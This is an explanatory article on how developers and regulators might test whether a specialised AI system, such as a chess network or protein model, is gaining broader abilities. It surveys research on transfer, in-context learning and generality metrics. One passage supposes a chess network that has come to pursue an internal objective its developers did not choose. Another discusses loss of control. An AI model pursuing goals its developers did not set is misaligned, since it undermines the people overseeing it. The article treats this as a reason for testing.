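# Testing whether a specialised AI system is becoming general

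## What it means for a specialised AI system to become general

A specialised AI system is one that its developers trained or adapted to do a single kind of task, such as playing a board game or predicting the shape of a protein. Some of these systems are very good at their task. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts AlphaFold as superhuman because it predicts three-dimensional protein structures from amino acid sequences more accurately than the best scientists. AlphaGo, which Google DeepMind built to play Go, beats the strongest human players but, as *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) notes, is not competent at anything else.

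A system trained for one field may not stay limited to it. Training reinforces whatever helps on the task, and some of that may be useful elsewhere. A developer may therefore want to check during training whether the system is picking up abilities, problem-solving methods or goals that nobody planned.

A chess engine takes in a position and returns a move. Its target domain, meaning the range of tasks its developers intend it to do, is chess. If the engine could also play draughts, that would be a side capability, meaning an ability outside the target domain that the developers did not set out to produce. Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, take in text and predict what comes next. Their developers usually intend them to do almost anything that people do with text, so very little lies outside the target domain. But if a hospital adapts one to summarise patient records,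 the target domain becomes small, and the model's ability to write computer code, which the hospital didn't ask for, becomes a side capability.

Generality is how wide a range of different tasks a system can do competently. It is separate from how well the system does any one task, so a mediocre chatbot is more general than AlphaGo, which only plays Go. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) makes the same distinction for regulators, stating that a general-purpose model need not be among the most capable models of its time.

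This definition is hard to apply because the number of "different tasks" depends on how one describes the work. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) gives the example of a language model that translates messages on a social media platform. The model looks very general if its use is described as "social media", but about as narrow as a system can be if it is described as next-token prediction (guessing the next word or piece of a word). Training a system on a single task doesn't guarantee that it will be narrow. Next-token prediction is one task, but the text to predict includes chemistry, law and gossip, and predicting all of it well takes many abilities. A short definition on the forum LessWrong attributes a fairly large degree of generality to language models because the domain of text is itself large.

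A tester has to define the target domain before running any tests, because the results can't determine where its boundary lies. Chess puzzles clearly belong to a chess engine's domain and draughts clearly does not, but chess with the back-rank pieces shuffled is a borderline case. A system can also become broader within one field. ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, generates new protein sequences, predicts their structure and annotates their function, among other tasks. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) describes this as generality within biology, not across domains. Whether it counts as "becoming general" depends on whether the developer defined the target domain as one protein task or all of them.

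### Training and its vocabulary

A neural network, the kind of program behind almost all modern AI, consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights. A training program adjusts the weights by running the network on some data, scoring the output, changing the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeating this an enormous number of times. Developers choose the data and the score, but they do not write the resulting skills by hand. Testing is needed to find out what those skills are because, as *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) emphasises, developers cannot simply read them off the finished weights.

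A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point in training. Developers save checkpoints so they can resume a run after a crash, but a tester can also give the same test to each one and see roughly when an ability appeared.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. It changes the weights, usually by much less than the original training did. The hospital in the example above would fine-tune a language model on patient records and good summaries of them.

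In-context learning lets a model pick up a new task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. For example, if someone types a few words, each followed by its spelling backwards, and then adds a new word, the model reverses that one too. When this works on tasks unlike the training data, it is evidence that the network has some way of learning of its own, beyond the skills it gained in training.

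### Abilities, methods and objectives

"Becoming general" can refer to different changes inside a system. The system may gain new abilities outside its domain. It may gain a general method, meaning a way of learning or solving problems that works on tasks that were not in its training. Or it may develop an internal objective, meaning a goal represented inside the model that guides its choices and may differ from the goal it was trained on. Any of these changes can occur without the others, though people often discuss them as if they came together.

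Suppose a developer trains a chess network to predict human players' moves from millions of recorded games. Strong and weak players make different moves, so the network might also learn to estimate a player's strength from a single game. This would be a side capability, one the developer was not aiming for. It would not require a general method, because playing strength is another pattern in the game records, and it would not require the network to have goals.

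Now suppose that the training data consists of thousands of small, invented board games, with each game's rules included in the input. If a network can then play an unfamiliar game well from its rules, it has a general method, at least for board games. It may still be useless at everything else. For example, it cannot summarise a paragraph, because it has no way to take one as input.

A training procedure can be general even if the networks it produces are not. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, is the standard example. *Chess AI* (2021) describes it as a single architecture that reached state-of-the-art results in chess, shogi and Go. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network cannot play Go. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) classes AlphaZero as narrow AI because it learned each game by practising that game and carried nothing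 over from one to another. A developer who watches a specialised system for signs of generality needs evidence about the trained network, and the success of the same training procedure in several fields does not provide it.

An internal objective needs no breadth either. Imagine a chess network that learned from games in which the winner had nearly always captured more pieces. Its developers trained it to win. It might instead have come to aim at capturing pieces, and in most positions nobody could tell the difference. The mismatch would show only where the two goals conflict, for instance when the winning move is to give up the queen. This network plays chess and nothing else and has no general method of learning, yet it is pursuing something its developers did not choose. (A network that grabs pieces might also be following a collection of habits, with no goal represented anywhere inside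 it, and behaviour in ordinary games will not separate the two explanations.)

Aguirre similarly treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as distinct properties in his account of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a system that can match people across most kinds of mental work. He observes that current systems can be highly capable but narrow, general but in need of constant human oversight, or autonomous but limited in scope. Autonomy is not quite the same as having an internal objective, since a system can act for a long time without supervision and still do only what its training rewarded. But side capabilities and internal objectives also need different tests, because a quiz on unrelated subjects might reveal a side capability but would reveal nothing about the piece-grabbing chess network.

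### Narrow from the start, or narrowed afterwards

A developer can make a specialised AI system by training a network from scratch on data from one field, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero, or by narrowing a general model, usually through fine-tuning. The difference affects almost every choice a tester makes, because a network trained from scratch has to develop any generality during training, while a narrowed model was general at the outset and may have kept that generality without using it.

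Specialised AI systems are now more often narrowed from general models than built narrow, according to Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) in *On the creation of narrow AI*. Much of the reason is convenience, since one general model can serve many uses, but their experiments suggest another. They trained small networks on strings of zeros and ones. In each of four easy tasks, the network had to determine whether the number of ones in 4 particular positions was odd or even. The hard task was the same but covered all 16 of those positions together. When the networks were trained only on the hard task, 0 out of 40 learned it within two billion samples. When the training data also included the easy tasks, 27 out of 40 learned it, typically within the first 200 million samples. Broad training may therefore be the only practical way to produce some narrow skills, in which case a developer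 who wants one of them will end up with a broader system than planned.

It is unclear how often this happens outside toy problems. Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and point out that narrow data works well enough in many fields, such as self-driving cars, which don't need to be trained on a library of text.

A second experiment in the same work bears on whether narrowing a network removes abilities. The networks had learned two separate families of these odd-or-even tasks. The researchers wanted to keep one family and lose the other, so they pruned each network, deleting the neurons (its individual computing units) that mattered least to the family they wanted to keep. Even after the heaviest pruning that the wanted task could survive, a small amount of extra training often restored some of the unwanted performance. The outcome varied with the random numbers that each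 network started from, and in some runs pruning removed the unwanted task permanently. Further training with a penalty that pushed whole groups of weights towards zero also helped, and the researchers show one network in which it made the removal permanent.

These networks are tiny, so their percentages can't be assumed to hold for commercial models. But ordinary fine-tuning deletes no neurons, so there is even less reason to assume that a fine-tuned model has lost the abilities it no longer displays. If the hospital's summariser responds to a request for computer code by summarising the request, that is poor evidence that it cannot write code.

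The natural comparison for a network trained from scratch is the same network before training or at an earlier checkpoint, because the tester is looking for an ability that was absent and then appears. The network's inputs limit the possible tests. A chess network accepts positions, so the tester has to express any task outside chess as something that looks like a position. A low score probably means the ability is missing, provided the test presents the task in a form the network can use.

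A narrowed model is best compared with the general model it came from. A low score is much harder to interpret here, because the ability may be lost, suppressed, or not triggered by the way the tester asked. The tester therefore has to try to recover the ability by rewording the requests, adding worked examples to the input, or retraining the model a little. A score above the parent model's would be the clearest sign that the fine-tuning had produced something new, since narrow training can sometimes add abilities.

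### Why developers and regulators want to know

One reason is misuse. A system with unplanned abilities may help someone do harm that its developers never considered, and Michaud and colleagues suggest that narrow systems may have fewer dangerous capabilities of this kind. But a narrow system could still be dangerous, so a test that finds no generality does not show that a system is safe. ESM3 works only within biology, yet Qureshi and colleagues judge that it could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier. Their rating is subjective and based on the model's documentation rather than on measurements, and they cite other researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add to real-world risk.

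The other main worry is loss of control. Michaud and colleagues note that a system needs a wide range of skills to act on its own in the world, and Aguirre sees the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. On Aguirre's view, growing generality in a specialised system is an early warning. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reasonably caution in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that more limited systems can also be hard to control if people deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions.

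The distinction between specialised and general systems also matters in law. The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of models that display "significant generality", and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) exclude a model that can only play chess. Some proposals would attach much greater consequences to the distinction. Aguirre wants lighter oversight for specialised systems and hard limits on the most capable general ones. In the United States, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would prohibit systems that match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. Its definition also covers a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" such capabilities, so a narrowed model could be prohibited because of what it could do after a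 little retraining, even if it can't do those things today.

### A matter of degree

Generality comes in degrees, even though laws need a threshold. The best-known framework, Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, grades a system's performance on several levels but classes its breadth only as narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, prefer five levels of generality, the highest being a system that can do all human cognitive tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents these five levels as a direct response to DeepMind's two categories.

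Even a five-level scale is coarse for a specialised system. The third level already requires success across domains that call on different cognitive capabilities, such as linguistic, logical and creative ones. A protein model or a chess network could change a great deal without coming near that level. The developer of such a system needs tests that detect small changes in generality near the bottom of the scale, as well as a check on whether the system has crossed a threshold set by a regulator or the company.

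Say a chess network solves 2% of a set of simple logic puzzles, written as board positions, at an early checkpoint, and 9% at a later one. The network is not general by any sensible definition. But if the rise is larger than chance would explain, the developer has learned that training on chess is producing some ability besides chess, and can investigate before the next checkpoint. In a narrowed model, scores that don't fall may be the informative result. The hospital expects its summariser to get worse at writing code as fine-tuning goes on. If its coding scores stay flat, the model is still as general as it was when the hospital acquired it.

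## How narrow training can produce broad abilities

Training a network on one task can give it abilities outside that task in several ways. The task may depend on simpler skills that are also useful elsewhere. The training data may be so varied that the network does better by learning to pick up new patterns than by memorising old ones. Or the output may be in a format, such as text or video, that can express the answers to many tasks.

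Some of the evidence comes from networks trained from scratch on data from one field, and some from general language models trained further on games or puzzles. A language model has already learned a lot of mathematics before training on puzzles, so any improvement in its mathematics afterwards is weak evidence that a chess engine could learn algebra.

### Simple skills that a harder task depends on

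Experiments by Michaud and colleagues show how one skill can depend on others. In their task, compositional multitask sparse parity, each input string begins with a few control bits that determine which positions count in the rest of the string. The network must answer 1 if the number of ones in those positions is odd, and 0 if it is even.

A small version might have two control bits and six task bits. When the first control bit is on, positions 1 and 4 count. When the second is on, positions 2 and 5 count. When both are on, all four of those positions count. For the task bits 101110, the correct answers are:

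| Control bits | Positions that count | Bits in those positions | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 and 4 | 1, 1 | 0 (even) |
| 01 | 2 and 5 | 0, 1 | 1 (odd) |
| 11 | 1, 2, 4 and 5 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1 (odd) |

The network has to learn from examples which positions go with which control bit. Once it can do both simple tasks, the combined task is easy, because its answer is 1 exactly when the answers to the two simple tasks differ.

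In the main experiment, each simple task depended on 4 of the 64 task bits, and the combined task depended on 16. Finding all 16 positions at once is very hard because a network that has found 15 still gets only half of its answers right, which is no better than guessing. There are also about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose 4. With the simple tasks in its training data, a network can find four small sets of positions and then combine the results.

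Michaud and colleagues found that 27 of 40 networks learned the combined task when trained on it alongside the simple ones, and none learned it alone. They suggest that a network works out the four simple answers in its first layer of neurons and combines them in its second. Networks with only one such layer learned more slowly and less reliably, as expected if this explanation is right. But 19 out of 40 still succeeded, so the simple tasks must also help in some way that doesn't require a second layer.

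The extra skills in the experiment came from the easy tasks that the researchers added, and the networks that saw only the hard task failed to learn it. The experiment therefore does not show that narrow data produces broad skills. A developer could add such easy tasks without thinking of it as making the system more general. For example, a company training a model to prove theorems might add arithmetic exercises to help it learn faster, and end up with a model that can also do arithmetic.

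Some of these skills may arrive with little warning. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) trained networks on parity tasks that do not build on one another. The networks learned each task abruptly, starting with the most common ones in the data.

Pruning experiments by Michaud and colleagues showed that skills a network learns together can also be hard to separate. After pruning, only 1,000 steps of retraining brought back some of the unwanted skill. That is too few steps to learn a combined task from scratch, so some of the original mechanism must have survived.

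Michaud and colleagues found hints of the same thing in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta. They deleted some of its components and retrained the rest on Python code. After enough retraining, it made little difference whether they had deleted components at random or chosen the ones that seemed to matter least for Python, so the model does not appear to keep its Python skills in a separate place. They did not test whether the pruned models still had their other skills.

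It is unclear how far this sharing of machinery goes. Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. A general model might consist of many separate mechanisms for different tasks, in which case a developer could in principle extract only the ones a specialist needs. Or its abilities might come from a single algorithm, in which case a strong specialist might need most of what gives the general model its broad abilities. The parity task is too artificial to show which possibility is correct.

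### Data that rewards learning from examples

A network trained on a few recurring patterns can do well by memorising them. Memorising works less well if the data contains an enormous number of patterns, many of which occur in only one place. The network then predicts better if it can work out an unfamiliar pattern from the first few times it appears in the input. This ability is called in-context learning, and nearly all the best-known evidence for it comes from models trained on human language.

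DNA offers a way to check whether language is special in this respect. Evo 2 is a model trained from scratch to predict the next nucleotide, one of the four chemical letters (A, C, G and T) that make up a genome. Its training data was narrow in subject but huge and varied. *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025) puts it at about 9.3 trillion nucleotides from more than 128,000 genomes, covering all domains of life.

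In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested whether Evo 2 could learn rules that have nothing to do with biology. They assembled 100 rules that turn one string of eight bits into another, for instance by flipping every bit or keeping only the right half. For each test they picked two letters at random to stand for 0 and 1, and another letter to separate the examples. If A stands for 0 and C for 1, one example of the flipping rule is AACCAACA followed by CCAACCAC. The model saw between 1 and 128 examples of a rule, then received a new string and had to write the output. An answer was correct only if all eight letters were right.

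With 128 examples, the two larger versions of Evo 2 (7 billion and 40 billion weights) got more than 40% of the answers right. Each doubling of the number of examples added roughly the same amount to the score. With one example, Evo 2 did far worse than a baseline that repeats the most common output so far. The largest version clearly beat the baseline from 16 examples onwards, and the smallest, with 1 billion weights, did so from 64.

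Copying outputs from the examples could explain some of this success. The 128 examples cover half of all possible strings, and if a rule depends on only one or two bits, the right output will usually appear among them. But copying can't explain success on the flipping rule, because no two inputs share an output, so the correct answer is never among the outputs shown. The largest Evo 2 got this rule right in five of eight trials (62.5%). Eight trials is a small sample, but a random guess would be right only once in 256 tries on average.

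Breslow and colleagues ran the same tests on Qwen3, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba, using random digits in place of nucleotides. The largest version they tested scored about 35% and could rarely even copy a string unchanged. Yet Qwen3 copies strings easily when the examples have arrows and line breaks between them, so a tester who saw only the low copying score would have badly underestimated it. For this reason, they claim only that Evo 2 can learn in context, not that it does so better than Qwen3.

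Evo 2 can learn in a way that its developers did not train it to, and this works on at least one kind of problem outside its field. That does not make it a general system. It still needs dozens of examples to learn rules that a person could often guess from a few, and it gets more than half of the answers wrong.

A general learning method can also be quite limited. Some developers deliberately train for in-context learning by filling the data with sets of worked examples. According to Breslow and colleagues, models trained this way generalise poorly beyond the tasks they were trained on. They cite a model that learned to continue linear and cosine functions from examples but failed on a combination of the two.

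### Output formats that can express many tasks

OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 is the usual example of a system that turned out broader than its training task. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word on web pages, but it could also answer questions about a passage, translate a little and summarise articles, because web pages contain examples of these tasks. For instance, people on internet forums often end a long post with "TL;DR" (short for "too long; didn't read") and a brief summary, so predicting the words after "TL;DR" means summarising the post. OpenAI's researchers got GPT-2 to summarise an article by adding "TL;DR" to the end of it.

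GPT-2 was not very good at most of these tasks. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) note that even its successor, GPT-3, performed well below specialised models on many tasks, but that general language models later replaced most of the specialised ones. They argue that video models are at the start of the same process.

Their evidence comes from Veo 3, a video generator that Google released in 2025. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, gave it a starting image and a text instruction, then checked whether the video solved the task. In one test, the image showed a maze with a red circle and a green circle, and the instruction asked for the red circle to slide along the white path to the green one. On mazes of five by five squares, Veo 3 succeeded at least once in ten attempts 78% of the time, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which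 was announced about half a year earlier.

The study tested Veo 3 informally on 62 tasks, with twelve attempts at each, and measured its performance more carefully on seven tasks, generating 18,384 videos in total. Veo 3 could outline the edges of objects, scoring 0.77 against 0.90 for the best specialised system. It did worse on visual analogies, which required working out how one object had changed and applying the same change to another. It could often handle changes of colour and size, but on reflections and rotations it scored below the one in three expected from chance.

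Wiedemer and colleagues write that Veo 3 was neither trained nor adapted for these tasks, but its training data may still have included examples of them. Video from across the web probably includes plenty of mazes and people drawing outlines, much as web text includes summaries. Veo 3's training task was narrow because it only had to generate video, but its data covered a large part of the visible world.

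It is also not certain which part of the system solved the tasks. In Google's service, a language model rewrites each instruction before the video generator receives it. Wiedemer and colleagues think the language model probably supplied the answer in some cases, such as a Sudoku. To check, they gave the starting images for mazes and two other important tasks to a separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could not reliably solve them. The video generator therefore probably solved those three tasks, but the question remains open for most of the others. Testers will face the same problem with any specialised product that contains a general model.

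The scores also depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. In a test of completing symmetrical patterns, scores with the best wording were 40 percentage points higher than with the worst on familiar shapes, and 64 points higher on random patterns. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore regard their results as a lower bound on what Veo 3 can do.

### Whether games and puzzles improve mathematics

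Several groups have used reinforcement learning to train language models on games or logic puzzles, then tested them on mathematics. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to a good result. If practice at poker makes a model better at algebra, the model has probably learned something more general than poker.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models to play against themselves at noughts and crosses, simplified poker and a negotiation game. They then measured the models' average score on eight tests of mathematics and other academic reasoning. Some were base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, mostly text prediction. Others were tuned models, which have had further training to follow instructions or solve problems.

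| Model | Starting point | Before games | After games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Base | 34.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Base | 39.5 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | Base | 25.8 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Tuned | 23.9 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | Tuned for reasoning | 60.4 | 61.8 |

The base models gained 8 to 10.5 points, but the tuned models gained only 2.0 and 1.4. Much of the benefit may have come from teaching the base models to use knowledge they already had, which the tuned models had learned to do earlier.

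Some of the game results support this explanation. Before training, the base model won 0.2% of its games of Pig Dice against Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash. After practising only noughts and crosses, it won 97.6%, the same rate as a model tuned to follow instructions. It probably learned little about dice from noughts and crosses. It seems more likely that the base model had been failing to give its moves in a usable form.

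However, when Liu and colleagues trained a model against an opponent that moved at random, its performance did not improve. Rewards alone are therefore not enough, and the quality of the opponent matters. They also used another language model to look for particular ways of reasoning in the games and in the mathematics solutions. Some seem to carry over much more readily than others. Late in training, working through a problem case by case appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. Calculating the expected value of a choice, which is very useful in poker, appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions.

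In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) took more care to keep mathematics out of the additional training. They started with OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, an open language model that had already learned mathematics, and trained it further only on four kinds of logic puzzle. They then tested it on 100 very hard mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right.

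The original model solved 16% of the problems. In the first stage of training, it learned to imitate correct puzzle solutions written by DeepSeek Reasoner, a stronger language model, which raised its score to 23%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the puzzles brought it to 29%. The researchers also tried a version that gave extra reward for correct solutions the model was previously unlikely to write, and this reached 36%.

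Improvement on a single attempt might only mean that the model has become more reliable at problems it could already solve some of the time. Maniparambil and colleagues argue that solving more problems when given 32 attempts at each shows the model can now do things it couldn't do before. That is stronger evidence, but it isn't conclusive, because a model that fails a problem 32 times might still solve it on the hundredth attempt. The test also had only 100 problems, so a gain of seven percentage points is only seven problems.

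The puzzle training also changed the model's written reasoning. Beforehand, the model almost never checked its work on the hard mathematics problems. After imitating the puzzle solutions, it made an average of four checks per attempt. Ordinary reinforcement learning then made its chains of calculating and checking longer, but the model proposed 70% fewer tentative ideas. The extra reward for unusual solutions largely reversed that drop, which may be why it produced the best score. Two developers could therefore train the same model on the same puzzles and get different amounts of transfer to mathematics.

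Maniparambil and colleagues attribute the gain to better searching and checking of knowledge the model already had, and do not claim that the puzzles taught it any mathematics. Some of those search and checking habits came from DeepSeek Reasoner, a general model, rather than from solving puzzles. The paper also cites several studies in which reinforcement learning in one field mainly improved performance in that field. Enigmata, another project that reported gains from puzzles, included mathematics problems in its training data, so its gains can't be credited to the puzzles alone.

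### Systems that stayed narrow

Chess networks trained from scratch are a useful contrast because they start with no general knowledge. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár trained a network with 270 million weights on about 528 million positions, each labelled with the best move according to Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. They removed unusual positions from the training data, such as those in which one side had three queens, and later tested the network on positions of this kind.

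The network's knowledge of the rules carried over well to unusual positions. It chose a legal move in 97.2% of positions with more pieces of one type than a game starts with. Even on boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% of its moves were legal. But it showed little ability to choose good moves on those boards, matching Stockfish's choice only 2% of the time.

The network also played whole games of two chess variants. Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back rank, which makes memorised openings useless. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black must capture them all. On the website Lichess, its rating (a measure of playing strength) was 1550 in ordinary chess, 1571 in Chess960 and 1178 in Horde. The Horde rating was better than only 8.4% of players.

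The network transfers less well to Chess960 against other programs than its rating against humans suggests. In tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the rating against humans hides this decline because humans also rely on memorised openings and so play worse when the pieces are shuffled. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), a smaller chess network's rating against other programs dropped from 2054 in ordinary chess to 1539 in Chess960. The choice of opponent can therefore determine whether the same kind of network appears to generalise.

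If a chess network struggles with chess variants, it is reasonable to expect little from it in other fields. However, *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025) points out that researchers usually judge systems such as AlphaZero by their results within the game and seldom ask whether the reasoning carries over to anything else.

The same is true of AI weather models, another common example of strong systems that have remained specialised. A typical one takes in the state of the atmosphere at points on a grid and returns a forecast for the same grid. There is no obvious way to ask it about anything else, and a good forecasting score provides no evidence either way about other abilities. Breslow and colleagues list climate projections and chess games among the places to look for in-context learning in future. Until someone tests these systems for other abilities, the evidence that they are narrow is mostly that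 nobody has seen them do anything else.

I would still expect most of them to be narrow.

Specialised AI systems are usually trained on one kind of problem with fixed rules, which a network can handle without any general way of learning. Evo 2 is a reason to be less confident that the largest of these systems lack one, since people had studied its biological abilities in detail before anyone tested it on bit strings.

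### Which systems are most likely to become general

The model a developer starts from matters more than anything else. Every system that improved at mathematics after games or puzzles was already a general language model. When a developer narrows such a model, training on the narrow task might even strengthen some of its other abilities. (Narrow fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves in unrelated conversations, but that is a change in conduct and not a new ability.)

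For a network trained from scratch, the variety of the data is probably the best guide to whether it will develop broad abilities. Even a single subject can contain very many different patterns, as genomes do. A developer has more reason to suspect broad abilities if the data comes from many sources with different regularities, if each input is long enough to contain several examples of a pattern, or if someone has added simpler tasks to help the network learn a harder one. The chess experiment used half a billion positions, but they all followed the same rules, and the network saw only one at a time.

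Scale seems to matter too, although nobody has established a threshold. Evo 2 improved sharply at the bit-string rules between 1 billion and 7 billion weights, but hardly at all between 7 billion and 40 billion. The larger versions had also trained on more DNA, so the improvement may have come from the extra data rather than the extra weights. A small network is less likely to develop abilities its developers didn't expect, but a developer who scales up a narrow system can't rely on tests of the smaller version.

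A system's output format determines which of its abilities people can see or use. Text and video can express answers to almost any question. Evo 2 shows that a much more limited format can also be enough, since its four DNA letters could encode bit strings. The key requirement seems to be the ability to produce a long, unconstrained sequence. A network that returns one chess move or one temperature may compute other things too, but people can't access them without examining its internals or retraining it.

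We have little reason to suspect that a network that predicts tomorrow's temperature from one city's past weather has broad abilities. We have much more reason to suspect this of a large protein model trained on sequences from thousands of species, because its training data is varied and it can generate new sequences.

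## Choosing a measure of generality

To test whether a chess network or a protein model is becoming more general, evaluators need a measure of generality that they can calculate from test results and compare between checkpoints. The obvious choice is the average score across many tests. Researchers have proposed better measures but designed most of them for large language models, and several work badly on a system that is excellent at one kind of task and poor at everything else.

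### Why average accuracy is misleading

A system's average accuracy depends on which questions the tester includes. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Llama-3.1-405B, a large language model from Meta, which got 62% right on about 3,800 questions that mainly required knowledge of natural science. If the tester repeated the 699 hardest questions 500 times, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, even though the model had not changed.

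The mix of questions matters even more for a specialised system. Suppose a chess network solves 95% of chess puzzles and 5% of logic puzzles written as board positions. It scores 86% on a test with 900 chess puzzles and 100 logic puzzles, but 14% if those numbers are reversed. If the network then doubles its success on logic puzzles to 10%, its score on the first test rises by only half a percentage point, which is easy to miss.

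Giving every field equal weight would help, but the fields would still differ in difficulty. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, add that tests differ in how often a random guess is right, so the same percentage can mean different things. A gain of 10 percentage points can also mean different things, since going from 90% to 100% is usually a bigger achievement than going from 30% to 40%.

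Tests also seldom measure only the ability they were designed to measure. Zhou and colleagues examined 20 popular benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found that one, a set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning, also required several other abilities. If a model's score on that benchmark rises, the tester can't tell which ability improved.

Even with perfect tests, an average score alone can't show which of two systems is broader. A system that answers every question in two fields and none in two others averages 50%, and so does a system that answers half the questions in each of the four.

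### Rating what each question requires

Zhou and colleagues instead rate the questions before testing the model. They call their collection of rated questions ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". A demand level is how much of a given ability a question requires, from 0 for none to 5 or more.

Each question gets a rating on each of 18 scales. Eleven are for cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five are for areas of knowledge. The other two are for how unusual the question is and how long it takes, which can make it harder without requiring more skill. For example, ten simple sums marked as a single question are harder to get right than one sum, but require no more skill at arithmetic. A separate rating records how difficult the answer is to guess.

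In a well-known psychology test, for instance, a girl called Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally isn't looking. The person taking the test has to say where Sally will look for the marble. This question might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rated 16,108 questions using written instructions with three examples for each level. To check these ratings, five people rated a sample of the questions and agreed on a level for each. The correlation between their ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86, where 1 would mean both ranked the questions in the same order.

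The ratings let a tester measure one ability at a time. To measure logical reasoning, the tester keeps only the questions whose other demands are no higher than their demand for logical reasoning. Otherwise the model might fail a question because the text is hard to understand, and the failure would count against its logic. The tester then works out the model's success rate at each demand level and fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

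p(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

Here p(d) is the chance of success at demand level d, and k is how steeply that chance falls as demand rises. The model's ability is a, the level at which it succeeds half the time. If a model solves 95% of questions at level 1, 80% at level 2, 50% at level 3 and 20% at level 4, its ability is about 3.

Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge. Repeating the hardest questions doesn't change this number, because the success rate at each difficulty level stays the same. The number also doesn't depend on how other models perform.

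Zhou and colleagues tested the ratings by using them to predict which questions each of 15 language models would get right. Given one question that a model had got right and one that it had got wrong, their predictor gave the first the higher chance of success about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they kept whole benchmarks out of the predictor's training data, the figure was 75%. The ratings therefore capture much of what makes questions hard for language models, but nobody has shown that they work for chess networks or protein models.

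Easy questions are also scarce. After Zhou and colleagues set aside the questions with higher demands of other kinds, they had none left at level 0 or 1 for measuring Llama's knowledge of natural science. They think the lack of easy questions is one reason their predictions were less accurate for the weakest models. A specialised system's side capabilities will usually be weak when they first appear, so a tester would have to add many more questions at the lowest levels.

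The tester should also check how the model's success rate changes with question difficulty before trusting its ability score. If a protein model solves 30% of the questions at every difficulty level, the difficulty ratings don't describe what is hard for that model, and its ability score is meaningless.

### The Joint Research Centre's framework

Burden and colleagues proposed a test of generality, based on ADeLe, to help regulators decide which models are general-purpose under the AI Act. They wrote their report for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. It is outside advice and does not bind the Commission, whose own guidelines rely heavily on how much computation went into training.

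They start with 14 abilities from earlier research and choose four that they consider most relevant:

- **Attention and search:** finding the relevant information or items in a larger amount of material.
- **Comprehension and expression:** understanding ideas in language or another form, and producing them.
- **Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction:** generalising from examples and learning from instructions.
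- **Quantitative and logical reasoning:** using numbers, rules and logic to reach conclusions.

Burden and colleagues accept that others could reasonably choose a different four. They leave out movement and bodily control, for instance, because a model can do a lot of demanding mental work without a body.

A model gets an ability score in each domain from its success curve. The tester can then combine the four scores, a, b, c and d, in several ways:

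- **Arithmetic mean:** (a + b + c + d) / 4
- **Geometric mean:** (a × b × c × d)^(1/4)
- **Harmonic mean:** 4 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)
- **Pass rule:** choose a pass line and require the model to reach it in a certain number of domains, such as three out of four.

With the arithmetic mean, a high score in one domain can make up for low scores elsewhere. The geometric mean gives more weight to low scores, and the harmonic mean gives them more still.

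Burden and colleagues calculated all three means for 15 language models:

| Model | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 4.40 | 4.37 | 4.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 |
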